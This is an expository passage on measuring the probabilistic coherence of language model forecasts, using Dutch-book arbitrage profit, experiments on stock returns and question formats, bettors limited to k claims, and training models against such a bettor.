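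*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests models against ten such rules. It scores violations by how much a trader could be sure of winning from a market that opened at the model's credences. One rule is that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Another is that the credence in "P and Q" equals the credence in P times the credence in Q given P. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation score about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions.

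Models with better scores on the rule for "P and Q" also tended to forecast more accurately, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92, though this may only be because stronger models do better on both kinds of test. For a rule about "P or Q", the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.24. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but their accuracy and their consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

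### Arbitrage profit

Checking credences against selected rules of probability can miss violations of other rules. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed searching for the best possible Dutch book instead. Since credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists, this search covers every rule at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the method to language models.

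Suppose we ask a model about n events. Let pᵢ be its credence in event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. A bet of size bᵢ on event i costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. A negative bᵢ is a bet against the event. The arbitrage profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the bettor's worst-case gain, and the maximum is the largest worst-case gain the bettor can get by choosing the bets. Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling the bets.

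In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. The bettor buys a bet on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a bet on the wide range for 0.2722. Each bet pays a third of a unit if the return falls in its range. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one of the purchases and owes a third on the sale. Otherwise no bet pays. Either way, the bettor gains 0.0111.

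This profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single credence. In the example, we can restore coherence by raising the first two credences by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111. Smaller changes can't close the gap of 0.0334. The general argument treats the bets as a game:

1. An opponent gives each case a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. This defines a coherent forecast q, and the bettor's average gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).
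2. If the opponent moves after seeing the bets, the best it can do is put all the weight on the bettor's worst case. The bettor's gain is then the quantity inside the square brackets above.
3. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent moves first.
4. The bettor then stakes everything on the event where q and p differ most, and gains that difference.
5. The opponent therefore chooses the q whose largest difference from p is smallest. This is the nearest coherent forecast, and the bettor gains its distance from p.

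Arbitrage profit depends only on how far the credences in a claim and its negation are from summing to 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.05, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. The score that Paleka and colleagues use is more sensitive near 0 and 1, so it gives the second pair about 0.057, nearly six times as much as the first.

### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date, and collected 365,100 answers. Each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without its name. The models gave probabilities for 14 events, which were the next day's return falling in each of four ranges and in each combination of two or three of them. In the basic test, Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

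The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.002067. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, while rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its credences would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, perhaps because next-day returns are hard for anyone to predict. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different law of probability and found a smaller spread of about 4.5 times. In that study, persistent incoherence was unrelated to how long the models reasoned.

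Adding 16 questions that linked two stocks raised GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit by 0.00244 on average. Extra questions can never lower the best available profit, so some increase is expected. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. The more closely linked sets gave profits 0.00097 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days.

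Irrelevant remarks in the question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of the largest effects came from a remark in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a remark pulls the model's credences in both an event and its complement towards 70%, they add up to more than 1.

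### Separate sessions and single conversations

The arbitrage profit for GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero when the model answered all 14 questions at once. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, because 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, almost every model they tested broke each rule more than half the time. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 was incoherent in one.

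The models can evidently make the short inferences that connect their answers when shown those answers. In Bjerring and Skipper's terms, they are logically competent, but their answers to separate questions about each claim don't yet reflect the inferences they could make.

The measurement also depends on how one obtains the credences. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1. When the test used the probability that the model's answer would begin with "yes", the average gap between the sum and 1 was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average gap was 0.122. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a gap of 0.064, about five times what random variation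 between its answers would produce. An incoherent result may therefore reflect the way of asking as well as whatever credences the model has.

### Bettors limited to k claims

Andrews and Sarkar could search for every Dutch book because their events involved few possible cases, but testing coherence is NP-complete in general. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) instead limits the bettor to groups of at most k claims linked by an inference rule. With k = 2, the bettor can use a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two wordings. With k = 3, it can also use p, q and "p and q", or the premises and conclusion of a modus ponens inference.

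Dragonevskiy proves that such a bettor can be sure of a profit if and only if the credences in at least one group are incoherent on their own. The gains and losses of a bettor confined to one group depend only on which claims in that group are true, so the result about distance applies to each group separately. The highest profit the bettor can be sure of is the greatest distance from coherence in any group.

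Suppose an agent gives credence 0.2 to each of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π. Any five of these credences add up to 1, so a bettor who can combine bets on at most five of the values can't guarantee a profit. If the limit is six, the bettor can sell bets on six values, taking in 1.2 and paying out at most 1.

For a fixed k, a program can check all the groups in polynomial time, but the number of groups grows quickly with k if every combination counts as a group. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

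Dragonevskiy infers that a model trained to resist bettors at level k should become coherent on new examples of patterns up to that level, but not at level k + 1. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes what resistance at level k guarantees, not what training produces. A trained model could also be coherent at level k + 1, or it could fail on new examples of the patterns it was trained on.

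### How doubt adds up along a derivation

Call 1 minus the credence in a claim the doubt about it. Credences are δ-coherent if the doubt about the conclusion of any inference is at most the total doubt about its premises, plus δ. Consider a derivation of n steps that starts from ψ₀, where each step uses the previous conclusion and at most m other premises, each with doubt at most ε. Then

doubt about ψₙ ≤ doubt about ψ₀ + n(mε + δ).

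Each step adds at most mε + δ to the doubt, so summing over the steps gives the bound. For the implication chain with credence 0.99 in each premise, n = 10, m = 1 and ε = 0.01. If δ = 0, the doubt about p10 is at most 0.11, so the credence in p10 is at least 0.89, as before. If δ = 0.01, the doubt can reach 0.21. The case δ = 0 is a classical result due to the philosopher Ernest Adams.

Dragonevskiy also writes that overconfidence in a derived conclusion exposes the model to a sure loss. The bound doesn't support this, because it sets only a minimum credence. An agent with credence 0.99 in every premise and 0.99 in p10 is coherent, since p10 can be true even if one of the premises is false. A bettor can exploit an agent that doubts p10 too much, but not one that ignores how uncertainty builds up over the derivation.

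### Training a model against the bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The plan was to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all four, and it was 0.024 or less for each. Dragonevskiy then looked more closely and found larger inconsistencies between different ways of asking the same question. Between a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question, the average profit was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

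Dragonevskiy offers a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and that each writes in their own style 80% of the time and in the other's style the rest of the time. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim probability 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8. Style is evidence about which author is writing, but a user's phrasing of a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

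The next experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit that a bettor with k = 2 could make. On negation, the median profit was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the facts. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required chaining facts fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, both of which keep the bettor's profit low. In one, every credence moved to 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and agreed with one another but no longer tracked the truth.

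Adding a penalty for inaccurate credences in claims of known truth largely solved this problem. Eight of ten runs met the stability requirement, and average accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the bettor. In a later comparison, the accuracy penalty alone did not reduce inconsistency between question formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. The accuracy penalty accounted for part of the improvement on negation.

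The prediction about levels had mixed results. In the first training experiment, the model's profit on "p and q", an untrained pattern with k = 3, stayed about the same as before training. But in the second, its profit on another such pattern, transitivity, fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, and all ten runs did better than models trained without the bettor. Dragonevskiy suggests that the training carries over to other claims that use the same words. The untrained model was already nearly coherent on transitivity, so it had little room to improve.

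A model can score well without having sensible credences, because any consistent list of yes and no answers is coherent. The 7-billion-parameter model's median profit before training was only 0.0001, but its credences were close to 0 or 1 on almost every kind of question, even though some of the questions were about invented things it could have no information about.

Matta and colleagues saw the same effect in another model. They asked questions that take two facts to answer, then gave the model the first fact and asked for the second. The full question can't be easier than its second half, so the model's confidence shouldn't fall when it is given the first fact. Its stated confidence, which was nearly always close to certainty, broke this rule only 4.9% of the time. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it broke the rule 31% of the time.

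### How k compares with a step budget and a trader's time limit

| | Step budget n | Trader's time limit | Claim limit k |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The inferences an agent can make | The time a trader has to write each day's order | The claims a bettor can use together |
| What it requires or guarantees | The agent can derive what lies within n steps | No trader gains without limit at limited risk | No bettor has a sure gain on a group of k linked claims |
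| Can a finite test settle it? | Yes, if we know the rules and premises | No | Yes, for a given list of claims |

Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in each of the chain's eleven premises and 0.5 in p10. Deriving p10 takes ten uses of modus ponens, and a bettor needs all twelve claims to guarantee a profit, because the credences in any eleven of them are coherent. But if the agent also has credences in p1 to p9, a bettor with k = 3 can profit, because the credence must drop too far at some link. Intermediate conclusions help the bettor just as they help an agent that has a small step budget and remembers its earlier work.

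A logical inductor can fail this test on any particular day, since its criterion allows limited losses. In return, it learns from experience. A bettor restricted to sure gains doesn't learn this way, so whatever the value of k, it can't profit from an agent with credence 0.9 that a digit of π too remote to compute in k steps is a 7, as long as the agent's credences in the other nine values sum to 0.1.

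### Coherent credences can be false

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Still, moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, as measured by the sum of squared changes, improves their total Brier score whatever turns out true. For example, if an agent changes its credences in A and not-A from 0.75 and 0.30 to 0.725 and 0.275, the sum of the squared errors falls by 0.00125 whether A is true or false. The improvement can be this small, and the credence in a particular claim may still become less accurate.

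A badly designed check can also reward a model for avoiding commitment. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) note that if a test penalises a model only when its credences in a claim and its negation add up to more than 1, the model can pass by giving both a low credence. Measuring arbitrage profit exposes this, because a bettor can buy bets on both for less than the guaranteed payout, but it doesn't expose a model that gives 0.5 to each.

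Most of these tests concern stock returns, future events, geography or the content of short texts, not mathematics. Khaitan and colleagues did use mathematical conjectures, but they compared the model's forecasts with its results, not with its other forecasts. A tester can list all the possible cases when they follow from how the questions are written. For unproved sentences, the possible cases may be unknown, so a tester can use only the logical relations already established.

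Those relations are enough to test a model's credences about the 10^100th digit of π without computing the digit. One could ask the model about each of the ten possible values in a separate session and check that its credences add up to 1. A model that gave each value 0.1 would pass, and so would one that was certain of a wrong digit.
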